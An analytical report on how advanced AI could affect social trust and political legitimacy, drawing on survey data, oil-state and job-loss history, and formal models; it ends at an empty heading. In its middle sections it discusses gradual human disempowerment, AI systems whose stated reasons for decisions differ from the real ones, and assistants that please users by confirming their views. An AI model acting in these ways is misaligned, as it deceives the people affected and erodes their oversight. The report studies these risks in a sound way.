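# How Advanced AI Could Affect Social Cohesion and Political Legitimacy

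## What social cohesion, trust and legitimacy mean and how they are measured

Social cohesion is the trust, ties and willingness to cooperate among members of a society, including across group lines. Political legitimacy means either a government's right to rule or its citizens' acceptance that it has that right. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people or better, could affect both. It could take over paid work and change how officials make decisions and where people look for news and companionship. Claims about such effects are hard to compare, partly because writers treat "trust", "cohesion" and "legitimacy" as interchangeable, although the three do not always rise and fall together.

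A country can be well administered without much political choice or trust between its people. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Rwanda* (2026), one of 137 country assessments by a German foundation, describes an administration that works well for a poor country. Rwanda led Africa in the World Bank's 2024 assessment of policies and institutions, and its local offices, most of them within a few kilometres of the people they serve, largely meet rural residents' modest expectations. But voters have little say. Paul Kagame, president since 2000, won 99.18% of the vote in July 2024 on a turnout of 98.2%, after the electoral commission had barred at least three other candidates. Rwandans also don't seem to trust one another much. In the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, only 254 of 1,527 Rwandan respondents (16.6%) said in 2012 that most people can be trusted.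 The figure comes from IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021), a catalogue entry that gives raw counts of respondents, not estimates for the population.

### Cohesion and the two kinds of trust

*The essentials of social cohesion* (Schiefer and van der Noll, 2017), a literature review, found that most approaches to defining social cohesion share three elements: social relations, identification with a place, and an orientation towards the common good. This is more overlap than scholars' long-running complaints about the lack of an agreed definition imply. Building an index requires more specific components. *Cohesion Radar* (Schiefer, van der Noll and colleagues, 2012), a study of how to measure cohesion in Germany, listed trust, social networks, a sense of belonging, acceptance of diversity, solidarity and participation.

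Some writers also include equality, well-being or social mobility in their definition of social cohesion, which makes its causes harder to study. If equality is part of cohesion, a rise in inequality lowers cohesion by definition, but this does not show whether inequality weakens the ties between people. For questions about AI, it is better to leave jobs, incomes and equality out of the definition and treat them as possible influences on cohesion.

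There are also two kinds of trust, which reports of "declining trust" may not distinguish. Social trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted. Institutional trust is the belief that bodies such as parliament, the courts and the civil service will act competently and fairly. Samarin (2024), in a paper for the United Nations' *World Social Report*, found that institutional trust had fallen sharply worldwide, while trends in social trust were mixed.

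The standard question on social trust offers two answers, "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Researchers have asked this short question in many countries, which makes it useful for comparison. But it does not specify who "most people" are, and a respondent may reasonably agree with both answers. It also does not measure trust between particular groups. *How trust returned to Rwanda, for most but not all*, published in African Arguments, draws on more than 400 life-history interviews in which Hutu and Tutsi participants rated their trust in their own ethnic group and in the other group for each year. Trust between the groups fell when civil war broke out in 1990, was lowest during the genocide of 1994, and later returned for most participants. This is compatible with the 16.6%, because a person can come to trust neighbours from the other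 group and still be wary of strangers. One weakness of the interviews is that they rely on people's memories of how they felt years earlier.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes between an empirical and a normative sense of legitimacy. In the empirical sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority, whether because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The normative sense concerns whether the regime deserves that belief, and philosophers disagree about how to judge this. For John Rawls, a state is legitimate if its use of coercion is justified, even if the state is unjust in some respects. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better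 than relying on their own judgement would. Bernard Williams held that a state must provide security and order and be able to justify how it does so.

Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the empirical sense, which is whether people believe their government has the right to rule. A government that controls the news might strengthen that belief without gaining any more right to rule. David Beetham takes a position between the empirical and normative senses. He argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stricter test than whether people believe it is legitimate. On this view, an opinion poll is relevant evidence but cannot establish whether a government is legitimate.

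Political scientists also distinguish types of legitimacy by what acceptance rests on. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) describes as the conduct of government with the people, between input and output. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), Schmidt and Wood judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. If a welfare office pays everyone the right amount under a law that an elected parliament passed, but gives no reasons and hears no appeals, it has input and output legitimacy but poor throughput legitimacy.

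Many scholars assume that good results can offset a lack of participation, and that voters' approval can excuse bad results. Schmidt and Wood explain that throughput legitimacy works differently. Fair procedure cannot compensate for bad results or for citizens having no say, but a corrupt or closed procedure can discredit both results and participation. De Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, also dispute that good results can offset a lack of participation. They argue that better performance makes a government more desirable but does not change its democratic legitimacy. Their argument concerns the European Union but also applies to Rwanda, where Bertelsmann Stiftung traces part of the president's authority to the security and development his government has delivered. This is output legitimacy in Scharpf's scheme, but by De Jongh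 and Theuns's argument it makes the government more desirable without giving it a democratic mandate. The disagreement matters for AI because a state that used AI well might deliver much more while consulting people less.

Survey researchers measure input legitimacy by asking respondents whether people like them have a say in what the government does. They measure output legitimacy by asking how satisfied respondents are with services or the economy, and throughput legitimacy by asking whether officials treat people fairly and explain their decisions.

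### Support for a government and support for a system

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which goes to the people now in office and depends on what they do, from diffuse support, which goes to the system itself, including its institutions and principles. Most survey work in this area relies on this distinction. Easton expected diffuse support to last longer because citizens hold a "reservoir of goodwill" that helps them tolerate governments they dislike. His *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975) raised the worry that Watergate had moved Americans from distrusting one president or another to distrusting all presidents. Easton noted that this change in attitude, though slight in wording, can be traumatic for a political system.

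So a fall in trust in the government doesn't necessarily mean a fall in legitimacy. A voter who thinks the chancellor is useless and plans to vote the governing party out is relying on the system to work. But the two kinds of support are hard to tell apart in data. Easton cited British research by Citrin and Elkins, who found that people's answers about political trust depended heavily on their opinion of whoever held office at the time.

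In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested Easton's account using a German panel that questioned the same people repeatedly, with 34,094 respondents over 29 waves between 2016 and 2024. The questions ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor and the government, through trust in parliament and satisfaction with democracy, to views on dictatorship, rule by experts and identification with Germany. As Easton would have predicted, opinions of the chancellor and government swung widely while the most general attitudes barely moved. But all eight measures seemed to reflect a single underlying attitude, with little sign of a second.

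They then tested whether people who were more dissatisfied than usual for them in one wave tended to be unusually low on some other measure in the next. They nearly always found this link, and it ran in both directions, but its strength varied widely. A drop of one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) in satisfaction with the chancellor predicted a later drop of 0.147 standard deviations in trust in parliament. The same drop in satisfaction with democracy predicted a fall of only 0.021 in opposition to dictatorship. There was little sign of the reservoir. When satisfaction with the chancellor fell by one standard deviation, trust in parliament fell by 0.16 among people with average earlier satisfaction and by 0.15 among those who had been markedly more satisfied.

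Discontent with a government spreads to the institutions around it, and past goodwill does little to prevent this. It seems to spread little to views on democratic principles, though the measurement is weakest there. Even respondents with fairly low political support mostly chose the strongest rejection of dictatorship. This may be because nearly everyone in Germany keeps that much commitment to democracy, or because some respondents know which answer is respectable. Many chose the middle answer on rule by experts. Germany in those years went through a pandemic and a change of chancellor but no mass displacement of workers, so the panel is a poor guide to the effects of such displacement.

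### When good numbers mislead

Fear can distort answers far more than politeness does. *A Letter to Rwandan President Paul Kagame*, by Jon Clifton, chief executive of the polling company Gallup, reports that almost everyone interviewed in Rwanda expressed confidence in the government, police, military and courts. The last time Gallup asked about Kagame's job performance, all 1,000 respondents approved. Clifton wonders whether people felt free to answer. Other sources add to the doubt. IHSN's record of the 2012 World Values Survey gives an average of 2.26 for confidence in the police, on a scale from 1 (most confident) to 4, which is only slightly more favourable than the midpoint. Bertelsmann Stiftung mentions reports that officials have altered inconvenient survey results, and treats the country's own Reconciliation Barometer as a showcase for the ruling party. Seven districts in that survey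 recorded 100% approval of the central government's role.

The low figure for social trust is also somewhat suspect, but fear is a poor explanation for it. The state promotes national unity and punishes "divisionism", so pressure on respondents would, if anything, make them report more trust than they feel.

Researchers can check what people tell interviewers against how people behave, by looking at turnout, compliance (whether people pay taxes and obey rules) and protest. In Rwanda all three would mislead. Voting is voluntary, but Bertelsmann Stiftung found that people fear reprisals if they stay at home. Community work is compulsory. Demonstrations need permission, and the authorities rarely let opposition groups assemble. Easton, commenting on a study of the Iowa legislature, argued that compliance counts as a favourable judgement only where nobody is forcing people to comply. Protest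 is ambiguous even in free countries, since marchers may have given up on the political system or may expect it to respond.

Distrust is sometimes justified. In a survey commissioned by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, the rate at which Rwandans encountered bribery was 18.5% in 2024, and the police were among the institutions more often involved. Someone who has had to bribe a police officer has good reason to distrust the police. A campaign that raised trust in the police without changing how they behave would leave citizens worse informed. The philosopher Tommie Shelby similarly argues that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly perceive the social order to be unjust. To interpret any finding that AI has lowered trust in an institution, researchers therefore also need to know whether the institution had become less trustworthy.

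### AI and the transition

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are agents that plan how to reach a given goal, use software and work for long stretches, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI. Researchers still disagree about how many years it will take to develop AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. "The transition", which has barely begun, if it has begun at all, means the period in which such AI spreads through the economy, government and private life.

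In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, identified four areas where AI and democracy intersect: elections, citizens' deliberation, government services and social cohesion. Research on AI and social cohesion is plentiful but contains little data. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies and found that cohesion had recently become the most common subject among those on well-being. Of the cohesion studies, 64% were conceptual, and 51% took a mainly negative view. These percentages reflect what scholars expect and don't measure what has happened to any society. The cohesion category is also broad and includes surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power. The review's main search stopped at the end of 2024.

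Besides theory and formal models, some evidence is empirical and comes from earlier waves of job loss, surveys and experiments, AI systems already used in government and private life, and trials of income support. The rest comes from written scenarios, role-play exercises and expert forecasts about the future.

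## Arguments and models for how AI could change cohesion and legitimacy

Most arguments that advanced AI could weaken political legitimacy start with the possibility that AI could replace something people now provide. Governments rely on their citizens' work, taxes and cooperation, and citizens rely on their jobs for income and social status. A more hopeful argument is that AI could strengthen legitimacy, for example by improving public services and allowing closer checks on officials.

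### If governments no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. By "gradual disempowerment" they mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI takes over the work people do in each. For the state, the argument runs roughly as follows:

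1. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because governments need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI could do most of the labour, generate most of the tax revenue and run much of the administration and the security forces.
3. Governments would then have much less incentive to look after their citizens.
4. With less incentive, they would in time give citizens less money, freedom and influence.
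5. Citizens would by then lack the means to reverse the change.

Some history supports the first premise. States needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people does more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts.

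Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by analogy with oil states. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern called the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government with oil money needs its people's taxes less, so it has less reason to educate them. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive when the money comes from AI. They expect it to be worse, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and must plan for the day the oil runs out.

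But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Norway, which had built a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, did better still. Researchers also disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only in certain places or periods, or a benefit.

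The weakest step is therefore the claim that a weaker incentive to treat citizens well would lead to worse treatment. Citizens could still vote and organise. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties court them because they vote. Drago and Laine reply that incentives shape institutions in the long run, because states must compete with one another. When weapons were made of scarce bronze, a small warrior elite dominated the battlefield. Iron weapons later made it possible to arm a significant part of the population, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine also think rulers who give in to a revolt can return to repression later, and that surveillance and cheap drones would make rebelling harder. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

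This makes the oil analogy more reassuring for established democracies than the word "curse" implies, since their institutions would predate the AI money, as Norway's predated its oil. But it is not fully reassuring, because Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Norwegians still staff its government. No country has yet tested whether democratic institutions survive when the state hardly needs its people's taxes or labor.

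Kulveit and colleagues worry that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. People would then have to rely on the state remaining responsive.

They also apply their reasoning to personal ties, which matter for social cohesion. People now turn to one another for affection, advice and teaching, and AI can offer all of these with unlimited patience. If people need each other less, they may put less effort into getting along. This argument has a gap similar to the one in the argument about states, because people may value each other's company for reasons that have little to do with need.

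*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to track a loss of human control. It analyses a decision by its "decisive coalitions", the groups that can settle the outcome if their members agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people. AI can also reduce human influence without taking a seat, by choosing which options reach the committee. The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. The model provides a scale for measuring disempowerment, but the paper does not yet report any measurements.

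AI might also weaken the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the idea that a free society depends on staying in a "narrow corridor", where the power of the state and the power of society are balanced. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards either a "despotic" state with far greater powers of surveillance or an "absent" state that loses legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI of their own. The argument about lost incentives covers only the despotic case.

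### How societies might react

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of the ways societies respond to threats. In these accounts, the effects of AI reinforce one another and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. Some people may organise against AI and others in its defence. Early choices may lock a country into one path, and AI may spread faster under some regimes than others. Some people may become attached to AI systems, while others resist pressure to use them.

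Expectations can also have effects of their own. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon take most jobs could cause a political crisis before it does. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity". Such mechanisms mean that change could take different directions, reverse or happen suddenly, and that countries could end up in very different situations.

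This is a good reason to doubt any single smooth path, but not necessarily to be optimistic. A backlash might slow the adoption of AI and preserve citizens' leverage, or it might lead to violence and a harsher state. Jedlička is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that those who hold back will lose out to competitors who don't. The disagreement is about whether organised opposition can withstand competitive pressure, and Jedlička's historical cases cannot settle it because they are mainly illustrations.

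### If people lose their work

Another argument is that people study, work and pay taxes under an implicit social contract, expecting security and a fair chance of a decent life in return. Paid work also gives them status and a place among other people. If AI removes that work, they lose all of this at once, and those who kept their side of the contract may conclude that the political system has broken its side. They may then stop seeing the system as legitimate and become less willing to cooperate with people who are doing well.

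The argument's first premise is that AI will destroy far more work than it creates. Stiefenhofer (2025) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* that if an extra hour of AI labour costs almost nothing, human wages would fall towards zero and economic power would shift to the owners of capital. How far wages fall depends on how many tasks still need people. Drago and Laine reproduce simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In a variant where AI cannot automate a few tasks, wages fall sharply but later recover.

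If wages did collapse, income support could replace the money but perhaps little else. According to Harvard's Ash Center, Oren Cass, an American writer on economic policy, argues that a cheque cannot substitute for a job because it turns contributors to society into recipients. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its framework on job displacement that financial support is necessary but not sufficient, that people are more than their jobs, and that work may come to mean something different. Anthropic has a stake in how people see displacement, but the point is reasonable. Students, carers and volunteers can have status and belonging without a wage, but they live in societies where most other adults have jobs. Nobody knows whether these roles would still provide status and belonging if most adults had no job.

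The weakest step in the argument is from personal loss to a loss of legitimacy. Someone who loses a job may blame an employer, immigrants, bad luck or the party in power. Only some of these reactions are directed at the political system itself, although Menzner and Schweizer's German panel data suggest that discontent with leaders spreads to parliament. The form of the loss may also matter. Drago and Laine expect large firms to stop hiring juniors before they dismiss many staff. If they are right, the first people affected would be young adults who never got the job they had trained for, and there would be no mass layoff to protest against.

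"Social contract" also has an older meaning in philosophy, which concerns what justifies political authority. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, judge the governance of AI against several social contract theories. Locke's theory gives priority to individual rights, Rousseau's to participation, Rawls's to fairness and Nozick's to protection from coercion. A government could still meet most of these standards if the economic bargain failed. It could also support everyone generously but fail Rousseau's standard by giving citizens no part in its decisions.

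### If AI makes government better

AI could also raise legitimacy. It might make public services faster and more accurate, and help citizens monitor officials. If officials then behaved better and citizens noticed, more people might accept the government as rightful.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good case and a bad case. In the good case, citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Politicians who expect such checks have reason to make fewer dubious claims. A small precedent is Rosie, software from a project that activists in Brazil started in 2016, which flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which researching political questions with AI made people better informed and better at telling true information from false. However, the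 gains were about the same as from ordinary internet searches, so AI would add most if it reached people who don't bother to search now.

In Page's bad case, the state has the AI agents. In East Germany's last years, the Stasi, its secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the Stasi's cost, following what people do online and perhaps listening to their conversations. Page cites a study of government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. A state that watched everyone might also report excellent approval ratings, but these would be hard to interpret for the same reason as Rwanda's.

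The good case requires AI systems to serve the people who use them, with little interference from their developers or the state. Even then, it is doubtful that better government would lead to greater acceptance. Software that checks expenses will probably reveal misconduct before it deters much, so trust may fall at first, and deservedly. Citizens may also lose influence as services improve. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, but they expect its decisions to be harder for people to understand or challenge. Output legitimacy would then rise while input and throughput legitimacy fell. Experiments on automated decisions give some idea of how people weigh these kinds of legitimacy against each other, but they cannot establish whether good results ought to make up for having no say.

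### Seven ways institutions could fail

Some damage could come much sooner, with AI that cannot yet do most people's jobs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways institutions could fail. It treats government as a loop. Citizens make demands through votes, comments, appeals and protests. Institutions turn these demands into decisions, then explain the decisions in a form that people can contest, which affects what citizens ask for next.

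Two of the failures concern what citizens think and say. "Belief homogenization" happens when many people write and reason with the help of a few similar models, which leaves public debate with fewer ways to describe a problem. "Belief reinforcement" happens when assistants that remember their users and aim to please them confirm what each user already believes. The two can occur together, since people may phrase their opinions alike even as those opinions move further apart. Both happen in private conversations, where nobody else can object. Neither is inevitable, because companies that want AI to make discoveries have reason to build models with more varied ideas, and an assistant that knows a user's values could explain an opposing view in terms the user finds persuasive.

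The next two problems arise because text has become easy to produce but is still slow to read and check. In a "congested bureaucracy", AI-written comments, appeals and complaints arrive faster than officials can deal with them. Activists swamped local election offices with records requests after the 2020 US election, even without advanced tools. Agencies may respond with complicated forms or paid fast tracks, which favour people with time and money. In an "epistemic flood", AI-generated content reaches the public faster than people can check it. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. The calls cost very little to make compared with the investigation they set off in several states.

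"Unauditable authority" is the failure most closely related to what Schmidt and Wood call throughput legitimacy. If an AI system refuses someone a benefit, its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. The system may make millions of such decisions, too many for people to review, and its developer may treat its workings as a trade secret. In "normative centralization", governments that buy AI from a few developers also import the values built into it, especially if they lack the skills to change the default settings. Models that anyone can download and adapt reduce this risk, but someone still has to choose their values.

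The last failure, "power concentration", is close to the argument about lost incentives. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, military and political leverage at the same time. In the past, people who lost leverage in one of these areas could often push back through another. IE University has published a similar list of dangers and likewise notes that the same capabilities could strengthen democracy if designed and governed differently.

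Safer models would not solve all of these problems, because a million polite and accurate letters can still overwhelm an office. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree. Their examples make the mechanisms plausible, but most do not measure effects on legitimacy. Institutions can also adapt, for instance by using randomly selected panels of citizens, which are much harder to flood with fake participants than open calls for comments.

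### A model of trust and controversy

Formal models can make arguments like these more precise by showing what follows from a chosen set of variables and rules. Whether the results hold for a real country depends on measurements, which neither of the following models includes.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, ask when public trust recovers from a controversy over AI in government and when it does not. In their model each person has a level of trust in the AI systems that make public decisions, and a perceived level of controversy about those systems. If everyone is alike, the equations reduce to these:

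- next trust = *a* × trust + (1 − *a*) × initial trust + *b* × controversy
- next memory = *γ* × memory + *α* × trust + *β* × controversy
- controversy = baseline + memory

Here *a* is how much people follow those around them rather than their own initial view, and *b* is how strongly trust reacts to controversy. Memory is the accumulated effect of earlier trust and controversies, and *γ* is the share of it that persists from one step to the next. *β* is how much one controversy contributes to the next, and *α* is how much trust contributes to controversy. The full model lets people differ and adds a network of who influences whom.

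A scandal pushes the system away from its equilibrium. To find out whether it returns, Lai and colleagues put the coefficients into a matrix that converts the distance from equilibrium at one step into the distance at the next. The system recovers if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which that distance grows or shrinks per step in the long run, is below 1. In the simplest case, trust does not affect controversy (*α* = 0) and *a* is below 1. Recovery then requires *γ* + *β* to be below 1. With *γ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.3, an outcry shrinks by 10% at each step. If *β* rises to 0.5, it grows by 10% at each step.

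The recovery condition does not depend on initial trust, the baseline level of controversy, or the size of the scandal. Societies with high or low trust can therefore be either stable or fragile. Even a huge scandal cannot make a stable system unstable; only a change in the coefficients or the network can. Longer memories and controversies that feed one another make recovery less likely. Echo chambers change who trusts the system but hardly affect whether it recovers, at least when memory is the dominant influence. Lai and colleagues stress that a stable system is not necessarily fair or legitimate, since an unfair one might recover from every scandal.

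The model's assumption that *α* is never negative, so that more trust leads to more controversy, deserves particular suspicion. Lai and colleagues reason that trusted systems attract more attention and that people react strongly when a machine they thought nearly perfect makes a mistake, but they call the assumption a modelling choice and do not claim to have established it. It is at least as plausible that distrust increases controversy, and the direction of the effect can determine whether a shock dies out or grows. Suppose that *a* and *γ* + *β* are both 0.8, that controversy lowers trust, and that the product of *α* and *b* has a magnitude of 0.1. If trust raises controversy, a shock causes oscillations that shrink by about 14% a step. If distrust raises it, the shock grows by about 12% a step in the long run.

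### A model of AI review in science funding

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models a public agency that relies on scientists to review grant proposals. The case is hypothetical because the two main American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, currently prohibit AI agents in peer review. In the model, scientists come to see funding decisions as politically directed. They can then review as normal, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or go to court. People in both groups tend to copy the choices that are working better for others, and refusing becomes more attractive as more scientists refuse.

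The agency uses AI to fill the gap. The amount of AI it needs is the share of scientists who refuse plus 1.5 times the share who flood, divided by the reviewing capacity AI provides. If half the scientists refuse and half flood, the gap is 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25 times the normal workload. AI that could replace every human reviewer under normal conditions would still leave a quarter of a normal workload undone. The agency can also pay reviewers more, within its budget.

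In the model, legitimacy rises when the public accepts AI review and when experts take part. It falls with political interference, public rejection and lawsuits. Sudden pay increases for reviewers can also lower it, because the public may see the increases as bribes. These feedbacks push legitimacy towards either recovery or collapse. The outcome depends on how readily the public accepts AI review. How fast the agency repairs its reputation affects only how soon that outcome arrives.

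Ray then simulated populations of individual scientists and citizens, so that chance could play a part. Every agency ended up with a backlog it could not clear. In some runs the public came to accept AI review and legitimacy recovered anyway, while in others both capacity and legitimacy failed. Small early differences in how people behaved could lead identical agencies to either outcome. Which outcomes occurred also depended on how the model represented chance. With a cruder but more common method, about half the agencies recovered fully, and about one in six became what Ray calls a "zombie", which kept processing grants after the public had lost trust in it.

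Ray's finding that capacity and legitimacy can fail separately also results partly from how the model is set up. In the model, legitimacy affects whether scientists agree to review proposals, but it does not directly affect how many proposals the agency can process. The backlog does not directly lower legitimacy either. In a real agency, scientists who waited years for a decision would probably lose trust in the agency. The model leaves out this effect of performance on trust, known as output legitimacy.

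## Evidence from earlier job losses and from the reaction to AI so far

Earlier waves of job loss provide the measurements that these models of trust lack. New machines and cheap imports hit some places and people harder than others, so researchers can compare what happened to each. There is much less evidence about AI itself.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In early nineteenth-century England, farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from its husks with a flail, which provided up to half their winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones ten times. The machines spread slowly at first and faster after 1810. In August 1830 labourers in Kent started to riot, and the unrest reached 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities.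 People called these the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on many threatening letters.

To find out whether threshing machines were a cause of the riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added machines recorded in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a machine on record and in 13.6% of the others.

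That comparison alone does not establish cause. Some third factor could have encouraged both machines and riots. Farmers who feared a riot might also have avoided buying a machine, which would make the machines' effect on riots look smaller than it was. Assigning machines at random would solve both problems, and Caprettini and Voth used soil as a rough substitute. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Soil therefore influenced where farmers bought machines, but it was not itself a reason to riot. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with none. The machines are therefore the likely reason for the difference in riots.

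Economists call a factor like soil an "instrument". The method works only if soil affected riots through the machines alone. Nobody can prove this, but Caprettini and Voth checked the obvious alternatives. Parishes with heavy soil did not differ noticeably from other parishes in poor relief, population density or the share of people working on farms, and they had not been more or less riotous before 1830.

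The study is strong evidence that machines caused riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots. With soil as the instrument, the figure was about 6.4. Some of the gap comes from poor records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine probably represents several. Yet 6.4 riots per recorded machine would add up to about 3,800 riots, more than the roughly 3,000 in the data.

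Machines only partly explain the riots, which also followed a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth, in an interview with the American Economic Association, compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs both a dry forest and a match. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the rest, presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as only suggestive because the soil method was too imprecise for smaller groups of parishes.

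The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Few of the rioters could vote, so they had fewer peaceful ways to press their case than workers have in a modern democracy.

### Robots, imports and elections

Where workers can vote, job losses have affected elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily a machine could do that job, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. Looking only at current jobs would have missed people such as a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi.

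Three researchers at Bocconi University found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. They estimated a gap of 3.5 percentage points between someone more exposed than three-quarters of the sample and someone more exposed than only a quarter of it. That gap is large, given that average support for such parties was about 5%. The link remained after the researchers accounted for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status.

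For legitimacy, their other results matter more than the vote, because a vote for a radical party is harder to interpret, for the same reason a protest march is. More exposed people were less satisfied with the government and with democracy. *We Were The Robots*, an earlier version of the paper (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also found that these people felt less able to influence politics, which is close to what surveys of input legitimacy measure.

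*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of trade, makes a similar comparison between places. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made the same goods lost jobs. The study isolates the import growth that came from China's rising productivity, to exclude changes in what Americans wanted to buy, and compares congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose by 13.2 points more.

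In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, exposure pushed politics to the left instead of the right. It raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points, almost entirely by reducing the chance of electing a moderate Democrat. Campaign donations from liberal donors grew faster in exposed districts. Donations from conservative donors seem to have done so too, though the evidence is weaker, while those from moderates did not. The same economic shock seems to have moved groups of citizens further apart, which makes the study more relevant to social cohesion than if it had found only a swing from one party to the other.

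Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and the 13.2-point estimate only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The Republicans' share of the vote hardly changed overall. They seem to have gained seats by winning narrowly in competitive districts, so a large change in who represents a place doesn't necessarily reflect a large change in what its residents think. Turnout also rose by 2.6 points more in exposed districts, so people there, though perhaps angrier, hadn't given up on elections.

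The political effects of job losses may appear years after the losses begin. The surge in imports was almost over by 2008, yet the Republican gains in Congress first appeared in the 2010 election. If AI has had little measurable effect on voting so far, that is weak evidence that it won't have one later.

The political effects of job losses do not always last. Etzerodt (2026) argues in *The politics of industrial decline* that voters' reactions depend on whom they blame and whether anyone compensates them. When the Lindø shipyard in Denmark closed, the right-wing government lost votes in the affected area, but Etzerodt found that the political effects did not persist. People interviewed there blamed the government for doing nothing and credited the European Union with helping, and opinions of the EU improved.

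### Why offshoring makes people angrier than machines

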